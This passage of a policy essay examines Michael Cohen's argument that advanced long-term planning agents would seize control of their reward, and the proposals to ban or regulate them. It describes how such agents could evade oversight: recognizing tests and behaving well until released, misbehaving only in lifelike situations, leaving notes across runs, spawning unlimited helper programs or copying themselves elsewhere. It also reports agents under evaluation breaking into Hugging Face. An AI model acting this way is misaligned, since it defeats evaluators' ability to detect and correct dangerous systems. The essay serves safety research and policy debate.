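Bengio and his co-authors go further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* and propose a "Scientist AI" that has no goals and takes no actions. It would learn theories that explain data and use them to answer questions.

Even a system like this might influence the world through its answers. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy could predict that a bank will fail and cause the panic that makes the prediction true. The paper suggests two protections. One is to use a training objective that doesn't depend on interactions with the real world, so causing a panic would earn the system nothing. The other is to ask only counterfactual questions, such as what would happen to the bank if nobody read the answer.

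Scientist AI could still learn the wrong meaning of "true" from labelled statements, which is the same ambiguity as in the magic box. Without a goal, it would give wrong answers but wouldn't try to seize the labelling equipment. Having no goal also makes it a better guard than the ones Cohen discussed, because it has no reason to accept another agent's offer. The proposal includes using Scientist AI to block dangerous actions by other systems and to help researchers work out how to build smarter AI safely.

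Scientist AI is useful only if somebody acts on its answers. People may do that too slowly for some purposes, and a developer could then write a short program that queries it for the action that would earn the most reward and carries out that action. The combination would be an agent, and the 2022 argument could apply to it. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop Scientist AI. According to LawZero's web profile *Michael Cohen*, Cohen mostly looks for agents that violate his own assumptions, "with some success."

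### Where language models stand

A language model that has only learned to predict text is an imitator, so the 2022 argument doesn't apply to it. Cohen objects to calling the next stage of training "alignment", because that stage gives the system an incentive to gain power that it didn't have before. In October 2024, Cohen and colleagues described all the leading language models as reinforcement learners that a KL penalty kept close to a predictor.

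Whether that penalty breaks Assumption 2 depends on how tight it is. Cohen noted in his prize essay that OpenAI had chosen the strength that gave the best performance, so the penalty may not stay tight. The teacher experiment suggests that even a fairly tight limit may not be enough.

Other features of current models give some protection. Most of their training tasks are short, which weakens Assumption 4, and models that receive no reward while people use them can't run the paper test. Assumptions 1 and 3 seem less likely to fail, given how closely the late copy of o3 followed its grader. Developers didn't choose short tasks or reward-free use mainly to prevent tampering, and they have commercial reasons to abandon both, since customers want systems that finish long projects and learn in use. A model with a loose penalty that trained on month-long projects and kept learning from reward after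 release would lose all of these protections, even if it began as an imitator.

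## The 2024 proposal to forbid some long-term planning agents

Developers are free to remove the protections that language models have today. In their *Science* paper, Cohen and colleagues asked governments to ban the building of some agents before that happens.

### From withheld reward to planning in general

Cohen and colleagues argue that if people give an advanced AI the objective of maximizing its reward and at some point withhold that reward, the AI has a strong incentive to "take humans out of the loop, if it has the opportunity".

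This condition is easy to meet. Rewards can teach an agent only if people sometimes give less of them, and switching an agent off ends its reward. The strength of the incentive to take over depends on how much reward people withhold. An agent that expects people to retire it early has reason to attempt a takeover even with a low chance of success, but one that only gets an occasional low reward does not. "Strong" therefore describes the first agent's incentive better.

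Cohen and colleagues then extend the claim from reinforcement learners to long-term planning agents (LTPAs) in general. They define an LTPA as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer plan A to plan B when it expects plan A to be "more conducive to a given goal over a long time horizon". Jakub Kraus read out this definition when he interviewed Cohen for the Center for AI Policy Podcast in September 2024.

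Turner disputes that trained agents will aim at reward, but the 2024 argument does not need them to. For example, an agent's goal might be a shipping company's profit over the next twenty years. If its operators gave it a different goal in year three, the company might lose profit in the remaining seventeen, so the agent has a reason to stop them and to hide that intention until it can. Turner's robot had a similar reason to guard the button that could change its goals. The argument does need the agent to have a goal that reaches years ahead, and training on short tasks may never produce one.

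*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which Cohen and Bengio wrote with others a year later, argues that planning is the ability to worry about because any plan for taking control of humanity would probably be complex and take a long time to carry out.

Cohen told Kraus that some possible LTPAs would be "not only benign but magnificent", and that nobody can infer harm from the definition alone. An agent whose twenty-year goal was to keep people in charge would also fit the definition. He complains that researchers don't understand which LTPAs are benign or how to make a benign one.

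### What became of the six assumptions

On the podcast, Cohen gave a two-step version of the 2022 argument: advanced reinforcement learners will probably be extremely good at maximizing reward, and truly maximizing expected reward requires eliminating potential threats to it. He said this version was not quite careful enough, but that the longer argument ends up supporting it. The opening of the *Science* paper resembles the two-step version and names none of the six assumptions, so the following comparison is an inference from the paper's wording.

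| 2022 assumption | Its place in the 2024 argument |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses at least as well as a human | Partly kept: the agent must understand that people can cut off its reward |
| 2. It learns what is worth learning | Dropped: the agent only has to plan well |
| 3. It has no large bias towards the distal model | Not stated, but the idea of withholding reward depends on it |
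| 4. Testing the two models costs little | Dropped |
| 5. A takeover is probably possible | Reduced to the condition "if it has the opportunity" |
| 6. The agent probably beats weaker opponents | Absorbed into "sufficiently capable" |

The third row matters most. Suppose an agent is certain that its reward is the number on the magic box, which represents how good the world is. If its operators unplug the camera, the agent will not think they have withheld any reward, because the world is as good as it was. In its view, they could reduce its reward only by letting the world get worse. The threat to withhold reward works on an agent that believes people deliver its reward, which is the proximal model or something close to it.

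The 2022 article used Assumptions 1 to 4 to argue that an advanced agent would come to think this way. The 2024 paper seems to treat it as part of what maximizing reward means. That is fair for an agent whose program adds up the numbers it receives, but a reader who rejects Assumption 3 has no reason to accept the 2024 paper's shorter argument about reward. The paper's claim about long-term planning agents in general partly addresses this problem, since an agent devoted to the number on the box would still resist being switched off if it expected to raise that number by staying on.

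### Why passing a test proves little

Cohen and colleagues describe a difficulty that the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where Cohen was a research fellow, summed up as the question of how to find out whether an AI would try to bypass human control without giving it the opportunity to do so. If evaluators give a sufficiently capable agent a real opportunity, it may take it.

Evaluators could instead give the agent a fake opportunity to escape. When Kraus asked about this, Cohen agreed that it works as long as the agent believes the opportunity is real. The evaluators see the agent try to escape from a sealed environment, and they shut it down. But an agent that recognizes the test can work out that people will release it only if it passes, so it behaves well. Cohen said researchers could publish hundreds of papers over several years showing that the method works on the most advanced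 agents of the time, and all of them would be irrelevant to agents that can recognize the test.

The evaluators are in much the same position as the agent that cannot tell the distal model from the proximal one, because everything they have seen fits both a harmless agent and a dangerous one that recognizes the test. Suppose they think there is a 10 percent chance that an agent would seize control if it could. If dangerous agents always recognize the test, they pass it just as harmless ones do, and the evaluators' estimate should stay at 10 percent. If half of all dangerous agents would fail, a pass lowers the estimate to about 5 percent. If only one in a hundred would fail, a pass lowers it to 9.9 percent.

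Evaluators can still learn a great deal when an agent fails a test. The *Science* paper says only that testing is "unlikely to uncover these dangerous tendencies", so tests may sometimes uncover them. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, adds that an agent could hide such tendencies without recognizing a test, by acting harmlessly until a fixed date by which it expects people to have released it.

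### What the law would forbid

Cohen and colleagues want governments to bar developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and to put "stringent controls" on the resources needed to build them. They also call for mandatory reporting and production controls to prevent anyone from building such agents unlawfully.

Cohen told Kraus that the ban should cover systems that could escape human control and take over infrastructure, if nobody can run valid safety tests on them. If tests can't reveal what an agent would do, regulators can't wait for a bad result, so the paper judges a system by the resources used to train it. Osogami quotes its proposal that regulators should consider systems dangerously capable if developers train them "with enough resources to potentially exhibit those dangerous capabilities". He notes that the paper does not specify how much is enough, and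 that the only specific measure it suggests is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system.

On the podcast, Cohen said a regulator might set the threshold by listing the capabilities an agent would need to escape control, then estimating the resources and the kind of training that could produce them. His rough figure was somewhere above 10²⁰ operations, perhaps above 10³⁰, and he called the method crude.

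The authors did not think existing systems had existentially dangerous capabilities. Cohen told Kraus that the chatbots of 2024 were technically reinforcement learners, "just not very strong ones", because their strength came from imitating human text. He would exempt pure imitators from the ban, however capable they were.

That exemption may be hard to police. Kraus pointed out that predicting human writing can require more ability than the writers had, and Cohen agreed. He compared it to doing elaborate calculations to predict an essay that someone wrote quickly, without much thought. Someone might retrain such a system towards another objective that made fuller use of its ability. A developer could then do most of the work lawfully by building an imitator, and break the law only in the last stage of training. A law that measured total computation might miss that stage.

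Cohen accepted that the ban would also stop some harmless systems. He wanted governments to relax the rules as better research showed more clearly which LTPAs are dangerous, but he was not optimistic that anyone could ever separate the dangerous from the harmless very precisely. He thought governments could not safely wait for that precision.

Russell has also backed measures that depend more on inspection. Common Dreams reports that he and other experts called for registration of models, incident reports, and access for regulators to evaluate advanced systems before release. For future systems that could evade human control, they asked governments to be ready to license development, and to pause it if worrying capabilities appeared. A licensing body can approve a system after examining it, but the *Science* paper would not let regulators approve a sufficiently capable LTPA this way, at least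 until the science improves, because it considers such examinations unreliable.

### Models that notice they are being tested

When the paper appeared in April 2024, evidence that AI systems could recognize tests was mostly anecdotal. Researchers have since measured this ability. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave twelve language models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They chose the question wording separately for each model, because wording that worked well for one model could leave another scoring close to chance.

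They report AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. A model that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

This ability is far from perfect, but an agent can still be dangerous if it waits for the situations that look most real. Suppose it scores each situation by how much it seems like a test and misbehaves only when the score is below a threshold. Suppose also that its scores for tests and for real use follow two bell curves of equal width. The table shows how often it would misbehave in real use, depending on the risk it accepts of misbehaving in a test.

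| AUROC | Real uses with misbehavior, at 1 slip per 100 tests | Real uses with misbehavior, at 1 slip per 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 9% | 0.3% |
| 0.89 | 28% | 2.4% |

An agent that misbehaves once in 10,000 tests has about a 90 percent chance of getting through 1,000 independent tests without misbehaving. If it can tell tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.89, it would still misbehave about 24 times in 1,000 real uses. Evaluators could catch it by running 100,000 tests, in which they should expect it to misbehave about ten times. Running more tests therefore helps as long as the agent recognizes tests imperfectly, but the better it recognizes them, the more tests evaluators need.

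There are reasons to be careful with these scores. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, and a model working on a task may never consider the question unprompted. Their records of real use came from public collections that probably differ from any company's actual traffic. The scores also varied with which model wrote the record, which explained about 11 percent of the variation, and every model tested rated records written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most lifelike. No one has checked whether models answer such questions honestly, and a model could answer falsely to hide its awareness.

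There is less evidence on whether models act differently when they notice they are being tested. Li and colleagues review work in which Apollo Research saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being evaluated in up to a third of runs that tested for scheming. Anthropic reported that such remarks rose from 20 to 80 percent over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In several other studies, changing the internal activity linked to recognizing a test also changed the model's behavior on safety questions.

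Those last studies support Cohen's worry, since they show that some good behavior depends on the model's belief that it is being tested. They also suggest an option he did not discuss with Kraus, which is to suppress the model's recognition of the test and then watch what it does. Evaluators who can do this may not need a convincing trick. But it requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators usually lack for commercial systems, and it works only if they find and suppress all of that recognition.

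OpenAI researchers proposed another method, which takes a real conversation, removes the last reply, and has the new model write its own. Li and colleagues found that even after a model had rewritten the last nine messages, the models judging the records still scored conversations differently depending on which model family had originally taken part. The method also suits a chatbot much better than an agent that carries out a plan over months.

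Testing has uncovered a good deal about dangerous tendencies. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed that agents under evaluation would break into an outside company's systems. But the evaluation revealed this by letting the attack happen, which is the risk the Berkeley center described. The agents also made little effort to look harmless. The claim that tests will miss dangerous tendencies is wrong for systems like these, but it still seems right for an agent that is able to take over infrastructure and patient enough to wait. The claim has become stronger since 2024 because agents have become better at recognizing tests.

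### Measuring how far ahead an agent plans

A ban on long-term planning agents requires a way to identify them. This is simple for an agent programmed to add up predicted rewards, because its planning horizon is a number in the program that an inspector can read. According to LawZero's profile of Cohen, his result concerns algorithms that "explicitly plan over the long term" with a learned model of the world.

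Language models have no number that sets how far ahead they consider consequences. METR estimates the length of tasks a model can complete, but these estimates don't measure that. An agent trained by Google DeepMind's MONA method might finish a long project while choosing each step only for the rating an overseer will give it. Another agent might do only short tasks but use each one to pursue a goal ten years away.

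The phrase "designed to" in the definition is also a problem. A company could truthfully say that it designed its model to be helpful and that any long-term planning emerged on its own. A workable statute would have to cover what training produces, regardless of what the developer intended.

Boddy and Joseph's *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes looking inside the model. It separates agency from intelligence and divides agency into three properties. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps its preferences across tasks, independent operation is how far it proceeds without asking people, and goal persistence is how firmly it pursues a goal despite obstacles.

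To measure a property, they would run the model through many scenarios and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to find the direction in the model's internal activity that goes with it. They could then turn the property up or down by adding a multiple of that direction while the model runs:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the model's internal activity at some layer, v is the direction the probe found, and α is how hard to push. Boddy and Joseph suggest legal limits on the resulting scores, similar to those on nuclear material, with lower limits in sensitive industries. They also suggest mandatory testing before release and insurance premiums that rise with a system's agency. They expect the method to resist deception better than tests of outward behavior, because an agent can choose what it writes more easily than it can disguise its internal activity.

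They present no experiment and say the approach still needs testing across different kinds of agents. Goal persistence is also only a partial proxy for a long planning horizon. A program that retries a failed download all night is persistent, but it isn't planning for the long term. An agent with a twenty-year plan might drop a blocked task at once, because completing that task was never its ultimate goal.

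Cohen's suggestion to Kraus, that regulators estimate what kind of training produces dangerous agents, avoids much of this. A regulator could check a developer's records for training that rewarded an agent for results arriving months after the actions that caused them. This check would identify developers who set out to build a long-term planner, but would miss agents that learned a long-range goal from short tasks. Cohen seems to have deliberate design in mind when he speaks of systems "explicitly designed to be maximally competent at pursuing long-term goals".

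### Limiting how long an agent acts alone

Osogami, a researcher at IBM, accepts the *Science* paper's warning and calls its case against building LTPAs compelling, but objects to basing the legal limit on training compute. Much of the reasoning ability of newer systems comes from computation they do while in use, such as searching through thousands of possible next steps before choosing one. A system trained well below the limit could therefore plan better than one trained above it. Some agents may also learn from their own searches, so that they can later do in one step what once took a long calculation, and training can no longer be separated from use.

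The proposal would limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without a person. A cap on computation during use would not solve the problem. Osogami points out that an agent can store the results of one calculation and use them in the next, and that several people can run the same agent side by side. If there is good evidence that every sequence of up to 50 actions carries very low risk, regulators would let the agent take 51. Before allowing 52, they would need equally good evidence about sequences of 51. Without that requirement, repeated small extensions would permit sequences of any length.

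Only actions that affect the outside world, such as sending a message or operating a machine, would have to count toward the limit, not each word of private reasoning. A developer would tell the regulator which actions the agent can take, how many it may take unaided, and what evidence shows that shorter sequences are safe. Where agents work together, the limit would apply to their joint actions. Osogami admits having no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

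A limit of this kind has a practical advantage over the *Science* proposal, because counting actions is much easier than estimating a horizon. It also restricts an agent regardless of its goals, but it does not remove the agent's reasons for wanting control. An agent with a long-term goal could leave notes for its next run, so that a hundred permitted sequences add up to one long plan. Osogami raised the same problem of stored results against limits on computation. The agent could also use its 50 actions to start a helper program that obeys no limit.

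The evidence for each extension comes from shorter sequences, in which an agent waiting for a better opportunity would behave well. Osogami wants the agent's objective to include the limit, so that the agent either finishes in time or shuts itself down. This would address the motive if a developer could do it reliably, but Cohen found that a short horizon is difficult to enforce. Osogami presents the scheme as a baseline for further research and intends it to slow the growth of autonomy, so it is not really a substitute for the ban.

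### A ban or many smaller defenses

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the whole approach in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread and change society much as earlier technologies did, though they call this the median outcome and say they can't be certain. They argue that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make things much worse. They would rather reduce uncertainty about AI and build resilience through many defenses spread across society.

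If a ban went by what a system can really do, it would cost nothing in the world they expect, since no agent there could take over anything. But the *Science* proposal goes by the resources used in training, and would catch ordinary systems too. How much damage it did would depend on where regulators set the line. At 10³⁰ operations it might affect nobody for years. At 10²⁵ it would already cover any long-horizon agent trained on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024. Osogami estimates that model's training with a rule of thumb:

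operations ≈ 6 × parameters × words of training data

Training a model with 405 billion parameters on 15 trillion words or parts of words takes about 4 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Few people think a planner of that size could overpower humanity.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a follow-up essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that nonproliferation (trying to keep dangerous AI from spreading) "is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint". Osogami's point about computation during use shows how the chokepoint could fail, because a limit on training compute doesn't restrict capability that people add later.

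Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, quotes the essay's three features of an extraordinary intervention. Such an intervention restricts activity on the basis of anticipated harm, limits people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal processes of governance. The *Science* proposal has the first feature. Controls on resources would give it the second, because they would restrict chip makers and data centers that had harmed nobody. The third would not necessarily apply, since a legislature could pass the ban like any other law.

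If Cohen is right about these agents, nobody could regulate after the first disaster, so it is hard to avoid acting on anticipated harm. Resilience also means something different against such an agent than against a criminal with a chatbot, because having many defenders doesn't help against an agent that can outplay them all. Yet Cohen gave resilience a role without using the word. He told Kraus that how much intelligence an agent needs to escape depends on the world it is in, and that people might make a world where escape takes more. Better defenses would raise the level of ability at which an agent becomes dangerous, so a regulator could set a higher limit.

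The follow-up essay concedes that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. It warns that if this continues, they may have to resort to nonproliferation, although it is more onerous and less effective than resilience. So even on Kapoor's view, the case against a ban depends partly on governments making investments they have mostly not made.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to infer from AI's gradual effects that it is like past technologies, but suggests that their policy conclusions may still be right. If AI is exceptional, the argument goes, the United States and its allies must not slow their defenses while adversaries speed up their attacks.

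Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) makes a similar point about commerce, that slowing American companies risks giving China an advantage. Cohen told Kraus that governments could sign treaties and verify compliance, and restrict exports of the necessary hardware to countries with which diplomacy might fail. The worry about China is strongest for systems that stay under their owners' control. If the 2024 argument is right, a sufficiently capable long-term planning agent would serve neither country, and a government that understood this would have little reason to build one first. Persuading governments of this would be hard, and Cohen himself thought it unlikely that every country that matters would adopt a ban.

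### What existing laws require

The European Union's AI Act uses training compute to assign extra duties rather than to forbid models. According to Osogami, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Llama 3.1 405B is over that threshold, and Meta was free to build it. The provider of such a model must document it, test it, and report serious incidents. European officials can also designate models below the threshold, and may consider a model's level of autonomy when they do. Designation only adds duties, and the Act sets no limit on how far ahead a system may plan.

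In the United States, the Biden administration's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, also relied on training compute. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill about AI that causes mass casualties or at least half a billion dollars in damage, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Cohen told Kraus that the bill was "not about loss of control of AI at all, really". SB 53, which California adopted in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

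Neither the European nor the Californian law forbids anyone to build an agent because of its planning ability. Cohen told Kraus that more transparency about companies' safety tests could help while a ban remained politically out of reach, and both laws fit his description of useful interim steps. Developers meanwhile have strong reasons to build agents that plan further ahead. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* noted in early 2025 that much research was going into extending the planning horizon of the most advanced systems.

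## How the assumptions helped the argument into print

The European and Californian laws stop well short of the ban that Cohen and colleagues proposed. Their argument has still appeared in two journals and a run of news stories, and come up at a parliamentary hearing. The six assumptions were prominent in the first journal but less prominent in most of what followed.

### Accepting the "if"

Cohen and his co-authors argued in 2022 that catastrophe is likely if six assumptions hold. A reader can check whether this argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion follows from its assumptions, without having an opinion on whether the assumptions will hold.

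Let q be the probability that someone builds an agent for which the assumptions hold, and c the probability of catastrophe if someone does. The danger from such agents is then q × c. A worried author might put q at 50 percent and a skeptical reviewer at 2 percent, while both put c at 90 percent. Their estimates of the danger, 45 percent and 1.8 percent, differ by a factor of 25, but they agree about c, which is the subject of the article's claim.

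Cohen spoke on Hear This Idea of moving uncertainty into the assumptions. For example, nobody knows whether developers will build reinforcement learners that plan over the long term or only use myopic ones. He told Kraus that the article is "not really making any statement about which agents we are likely to make". A reviewer who thought nobody would be foolish enough to build a long-term planner could still accept the argument.

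Stating the assumptions also kept the article from contradicting Cohen and Hutter's own earlier work. Their pessimistic agent would have been a counterexample to a claim that every advanced agent investigates its reward. It doesn't satisfy Assumption 2, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

But critics can use the list too. The reader who told Cohen that catastrophe didn't follow from the six assumptions alone only had to compare them with the conclusion. The step from assumptions to catastrophe does have gaps, and it was the step a reviewer was best placed to check.

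### How formal the argument is

In the abstract on the AAAI's page, Cohen and colleagues say they consider "a formal idealized agent". This agent and the models of reward it might hold make up the formal part of the argument, which supports the precise claim that the agent's ordinary record can't separate the distal model from the proximal one. They are cautious about the next step, writing only of what the agent "may conclude" from this.

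The rest of the argument is in ordinary English. Its claims that the agent would test the two models, that it could take control and that people would lose the contest all depend on the assumptions and the reasons given for them. Cohen's 2020 paper with Vellambi and Hutter, by contrast, stated mathematical conditions and proved a result from them. The 2022 argument has no such proof for a reviewer to check.

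Four of the six assumptions (2, 3, 5 and 6) are hedged with "likely" or "probably". Suppose each of the four has an 80 percent chance of holding for a given agent. If they are independent, the chance that all four hold is only about 41 percent, too low to call the conclusion "likely". Each would need about an 84 percent chance for all four to have an even chance of holding together. If they are not independent and each has an 80 percent chance, the chance that all four hold could be anywhere from 20 to 80 percent.

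Cohen could reasonably reply that the assumptions tend to hold together. Assumptions 2 and 6 are both about competence, and he defends Assumption 3 partly by saying that dogmatic agents are less competent, so an agent competent enough to satisfy one would probably satisfy the others. That pushes the figure towards the top of the range, but the argument doesn't establish how far, and "likely" premises don't guarantee a likely conclusion.

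### What is on record about the reviews

Cohen says the 2022 article was peer-reviewed, and Vice also calls *AI Magazine* a peer-reviewed publication. The AAAI's page for the article doesn't describe the review process. In his prize essay, Cohen reports that the reviewers accepted the argument, but he doesn't report their comments. The stated assumptions gave the reviewers a definite claim to assess, but any explanation of why they accepted the argument, including that the assumptions persuaded them, is a guess.

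It is less clear whether outside referees read the 2024 paper, which was a Policy Forum. *Science*'s *Information for Authors*, in a copy archived in 2009, describes a peer-reviewed journal that publishes original research "plus reviews and analyses of current research and science policy", and a Policy Forum belongs to the second group. An old version of the journal's guidance, quoted in an Academia Stack Exchange answer, let editors decide whether to send such commentary for peer review, though *Science* may have changed its rules since then. The Hebrew University's catalogue lists the paper as peer-reviewed, but under a discretionary rule the format alone can't confirm that.

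The two formats also require different kinds of argument. The *AI Magazine* article goes through its assumptions one by one over twelve pages, and a reviewer can check at each step whether the next claim follows. The Policy Forum has three pages to persuade governments to act. Showing what would happen if the assumptions held is not enough to do that, because a ban would have drawbacks even if nobody was ever going to build a dangerous agent.

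Cohen and colleagues used their argument about the limits of testing to get from the conditional claim to the policy. The skeptic who puts the danger at 1.8 percent could accept the first paper and reject the second, or accept both on the ground that a 1.8 percent chance of losing everything justifies a good deal of caution. That depends on how much risk people should tolerate, which the 2022 article does not discuss.

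### "Certified as valid"

Cohen emphasized the peer review in his prize essay. He called the 2022 article the only peer-reviewed argument that existential catastrophe from AI is likely. He told the judges that professional computer scientists had "certified" it as valid, and that they were obviously not deferring to effective altruists, whose movement was behind much of the funding for AI safety. He also offered to bet $500 against $250 that he would win prize money if Nick Beckstead, who ran the Future Fund, read both pieces. He needed a better than two-in-three chance of winning to make money on average from that bet.

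The first commenter wrote that the line about certification was a disservice to the essay and had put them off reading further. Cohen answered that he only wanted to give busy readers a quick sign that the argument was not "a shambles". A second commenter objected to the claim itself, saying that peer review shows roughly that an author is not an obvious crank and that people in the field will find the argument interesting.

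Cohen replied that reviewers aim to certify that an argument is valid, though they can make mistakes. He offered to bet on a survey of academic computer scientists, and drafted a question asking whether they would rather accept a dull but valid paper than an interesting one whose conclusions went beyond its analysis. The commenter declined, writing that academics would say they check validity, much as members of a religion would say they are more virtuous than other people, but that their conduct suggests otherwise. The two then discussed the evidence.

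| Commenter's argument | Cohen's reply |
|---|---|
| Reviewers make mistakes as often as anyone, yet journals rarely retract papers, so many published papers must contain errors | Reviewers see a paper first, so they have the first chance to catch its errors, and frequent retractions would also have counted against them |
| Reviewers in computer science don't check the code | Every science takes some trust for granted, which doesn't mean that its members don't care about the truth |
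| Authors can take a rejected paper to another journal | Top journals mainly demand more interesting papers, though some lesser ones do check validity less well |

The last argument in the table is the strongest, and made-up numbers can illustrate it. Suppose a reader thinks a paper's argument has a 30 percent chance of being valid, and reviewers accept 80 percent of valid papers and 30 percent of invalid ones. If the paper was submitted to only one journal, its acceptance should raise the reader's estimate to about 53 percent. If the authors were willing to try three such journals in turn, an invalid paper would get into one of them about 66 percent of the time, and publication should raise the estimate only to about 39 percent. Which figure applies to the 2022 article depends on its submission history before *AI Magazine*, which Cohen didn't describe in the essay.

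The commenter had reviewed papers without spending much time on the proofs, and thought journals almost never retract papers that a whole field knows are mistaken. But the commenter trusted some journals far more than others. This is close to Cohen's final position that passing review means a lot only at a top venue, and that the AAAI puts its name behind *AI Magazine*. They still disagreed about how carefully the magazine's reviewers check an argument made mostly in prose, and neither had evidence about that.

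Even if the reviewers were careful, the essay claims more than they could have certified. Cohen writes in it that the six assumptions imply a long-term planner "would cause everyone to die". The article concludes, in the wording Tangermann quotes, that such an agent would likely interfere with the information about its goal, "with catastrophic consequences". The essay drops "likely" and replaces catastrophe with extinction. The claim to have the only peer-reviewed argument that catastrophe "is likely" also leaves out the condition that the assumptions hold, and that condition made the article easier to accept.

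The reviewers also did not assess Cohen's estimate of at least a 39 percent risk, which he made afterwards for the prize. A reader pointed out that the essay's original title could suggest that they had, so Cohen changed it to describe the figure as "mostly based on" a peer-reviewed argument.

He also used publication against his critics, writing that outsiders should not consider the blog posts behind the objection about reward to be part of the literature. Turner's essay did appear outside the reviewed literature, but that has no bearing on whether Turner is right. The most serious objection to the article came from people who wrote on forums, so a reader who counted only reviewed work would have seen one side of the dispute.

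Some readers valued the review for its effect outside the forum. One called it "a massive win at least in a social sense", thought it was a weak signal on the forum but a strong one in the wider world, and expected to cite the article whenever someone in an argument wouldn't give them the benefit of the doubt. Another wanted researchers to get their most important claims reviewed as explicitly as possible, including claims about human extinction and when it might happen. Review can help persuade outsiders even if the second commenter is right about what it certifies, because it shows them that the idea has passed a test they recognize.

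### From the article to the headlines

Cohen announced the article on Twitter in September 2022. He wrote that "under the conditions we have identified", its conclusion was much stronger than that of any earlier publication, since an existential catastrophe was "not just possible, but likely". He described the article accurately, but the claim that catastrophe was likely was the part most likely to attract a journalist, and it makes sense without the conditions.

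The headline at IFLScience repeats the end of the sentence and credits a Google DeepMind scientist with the finding. Tangermann's headline says that AI will "likely" annihilate humankind, although his text quotes Cohen's conditions. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, left "likely" out of its headline, *Google Deepmind Researcher Co-Authors Paper Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity*, and used the word only in the opening paragraph. The story appeared under the same headline on other sites, including beSpacific.

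The headline of BGR's *New Paper By Google And Oxford Scientists* says that AI will "soon" destroy mankind. Cohen and his co-authors had given no date, and a few months later Cohen told interviewers that the necessary advances might take another 80 years. Das (2022) used the milder "might" in the headline, *Google and Oxford scientists claim AI might destroy mankind in future*, but opened the story with "a high probability" that AI may wipe people out.

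A reviewer who puts q at 2 percent can think that the article is right and that Motherboard's headline is almost certainly wrong. Readers who learned of the argument from the headline had no way to tell that someone could hold both views.

The headlines also used Google's name. *AI Magazine* listed Hutter under both DeepMind and the Australian National University. After Motherboard's story appeared, DeepMind asked it to remove the mention of the company. A spokesperson told Vice that the affiliation was an "error", that Hutter had contributed only in his university role, and that DeepMind "was not involved in this work". The spokesperson also said the authors had asked the magazine for a correction, which it had not yet made when Vice reported this. DeepMind declined to say whether it agreed with the article's conclusions.

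Cohen asked Motherboard for a similar correction, but its policy is to change a headline only if it contains a factual error. The headline contained no error about Hutter's employment, since his own website described him as a senior researcher at Google DeepMind. The second half of the headline was a better ground for a correction, because the article doesn't say that AI will eliminate humanity.

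Vice compared the episode to Google's treatment of Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher. In 2020 Google demanded that she take her name off a critical paper and retract it, and then fired her. Gebru wrote that when she asked whether she could publish under another affiliation, she "was met with laughter". But DeepMind wanted only its own name removed from Hutter's article, and Vice does not report that anyone asked him to withdraw it.

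### Evidence to Parliament

Cohen and Osborne were the first witnesses in the British House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's inquiry into AI governance. On 25 January, according to the committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Cohen told the members of Parliament that superhuman AI carried a different class of risk from the others: "it could kill everyone".

He explained the risk by comparing AI to trained animals, and did not go through the six assumptions. A dog trained with treats learns to do what its trainer wants, but if it finds the treat cupboard it can help itself. Someone who takes a bag of treats into the woods to train a bear will probably lose the bag. He said an AI that could take over the process that delivers its feedback would be in the bear's position, and would direct as much energy as it could towards keeping control of that process.

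Osborne told a story about a dog in Paris in 1908. People rewarded it with steak for rescuing a child from the Seine, and it turned out to be pushing children in so that it could rescue more. The dog was gaming its reward, whereas the bear in Cohen's analogy tampers with its reward. Exeter College, where Osborne is a fellow and which calls her Maike Osborne, noted the frequent use of "simple and amusing animal analogies".

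Cohen kept one part of the article's careful framing at the hearing. Tracey Crouch asked how anyone could regulate AI when experts couldn't agree on a definition of it. Cohen answered that AI was "the wrong concept" and that the danger came from a particular class of algorithms, long-term planners that use a learned model of the world. The 2022 article defines its agent by these conditions, and fourteen months after the hearing they became the basis of the *Science* proposal. Cohen thought a regulator could apply them by examining the design of the training algorithm, without deciphering the model it produced.

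Two members objected. Stephen Metcalfe brought up the "Terminator" films and asked why people couldn't just pull the plug. Cohen said that a much smarter system would avoid raising alarms while people could still unplug it, and might first copy itself to a machine nobody knew about. Metcalfe called the scenario unrealistic and changed the subject.

Aaron Bell had noticed the words "catastrophic" and "existential risk" in the pair's written evidence, and they reminded him of fears that the particle accelerator at CERN would end the universe. Cohen replied that academics had looked closely at both, and had found nothing to worry about at CERN but had found AI still concerning. His answer treats the two investigations as comparable, but the conclusion about AI depends on six assumptions, and Bell did not hear what they were.

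Osborne told Bell that the bleak scenario was realistic because AI is an attempt "to bottle what makes humans special", and so could be as dangerous to people as people have been to other species, such as the dodo. This reason doesn't involve reward, and someone who rejected all six assumptions could still find it persuasive. It is also much less specific, since it leaves open which systems are dangerous and what they would do.

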